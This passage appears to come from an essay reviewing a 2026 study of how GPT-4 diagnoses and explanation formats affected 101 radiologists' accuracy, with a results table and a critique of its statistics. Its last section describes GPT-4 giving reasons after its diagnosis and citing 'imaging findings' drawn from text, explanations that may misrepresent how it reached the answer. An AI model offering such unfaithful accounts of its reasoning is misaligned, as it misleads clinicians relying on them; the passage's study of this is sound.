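*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for text. In the study, 101 US radiologists each read 20 cases from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and typed in a diagnosis for each, based on a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group had no support. The others saw the output of GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, in one of three formats: its standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

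| | Standard answer | Five diagnoses | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no support (percentage points) | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Right diagnoses that radiologists followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

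The ranges in the last two rows depend on whether the explanation was correct. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no support and 7.2 points over the standard answer, though the study's abstract gives both gains as percentages. These gains amount to about 2.4 and 1.4 more correct diagnoses out of 20. The comparison with the standard answer is the one that concerns the explanation, and it is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2 points). The standard answer averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief reason, so it wasn't quite a bare prediction.

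Part of the 7.2 points may come from better advice. GPT-4 got one more case out of 20 right when asked to reason step by step, so radiologists who copied its answers would have gained five points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did better. But when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were right or all were wrong, they found no significant effect. They point out that this restriction removes the cases on which GPT-4's support made the most difference. It also leaves fewer cases, so the test could easily miss a real effect.

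Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. It did help compared with the list of five diagnoses, whose readers followed most of the wrong suggestions, but there is little sign that it helped compared with the standard answer. Radiologists followed 30% of wrong diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 25 to 31% with the standard answer. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept correct diagnoses. When the diagnosis was correct but the explanation contained errors, they followed it 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the standard answer. Persuasive reasoning did no harm here, but the X-ray study shows that it can when the diagnosis is wrong.

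The experiment ran in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Newer models may produce better diagnoses and more persuasive reasons.

### Text as a record of the computation

Step-by-step reasoning can influence a language model's answer only if it comes before the answer, because the model writes one piece of text at a time and each piece depends on what came before. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, about a woman with a tumour behind her eye, GPT-4 gives the diagnosis first and then lists the reasons, so the listed reasons can't have led to the diagnosis. Even reasoning that comes first may leave out what mattered most, and Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations can be unfaithful to the model's decision.

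In the same example, every finding in GPT-4's explanation, including the mass in the eye socket and the tumours in the liver, already appears in the written case description. A radiologist who reads "imaging findings" would assume they came from the scan, but the model could have written the same explanation without it. Researchers could check this by giving the model the same description with another patient's scan. If the explanation stayed the same, the radiologist could not use it to learn what the model had detected in the image.
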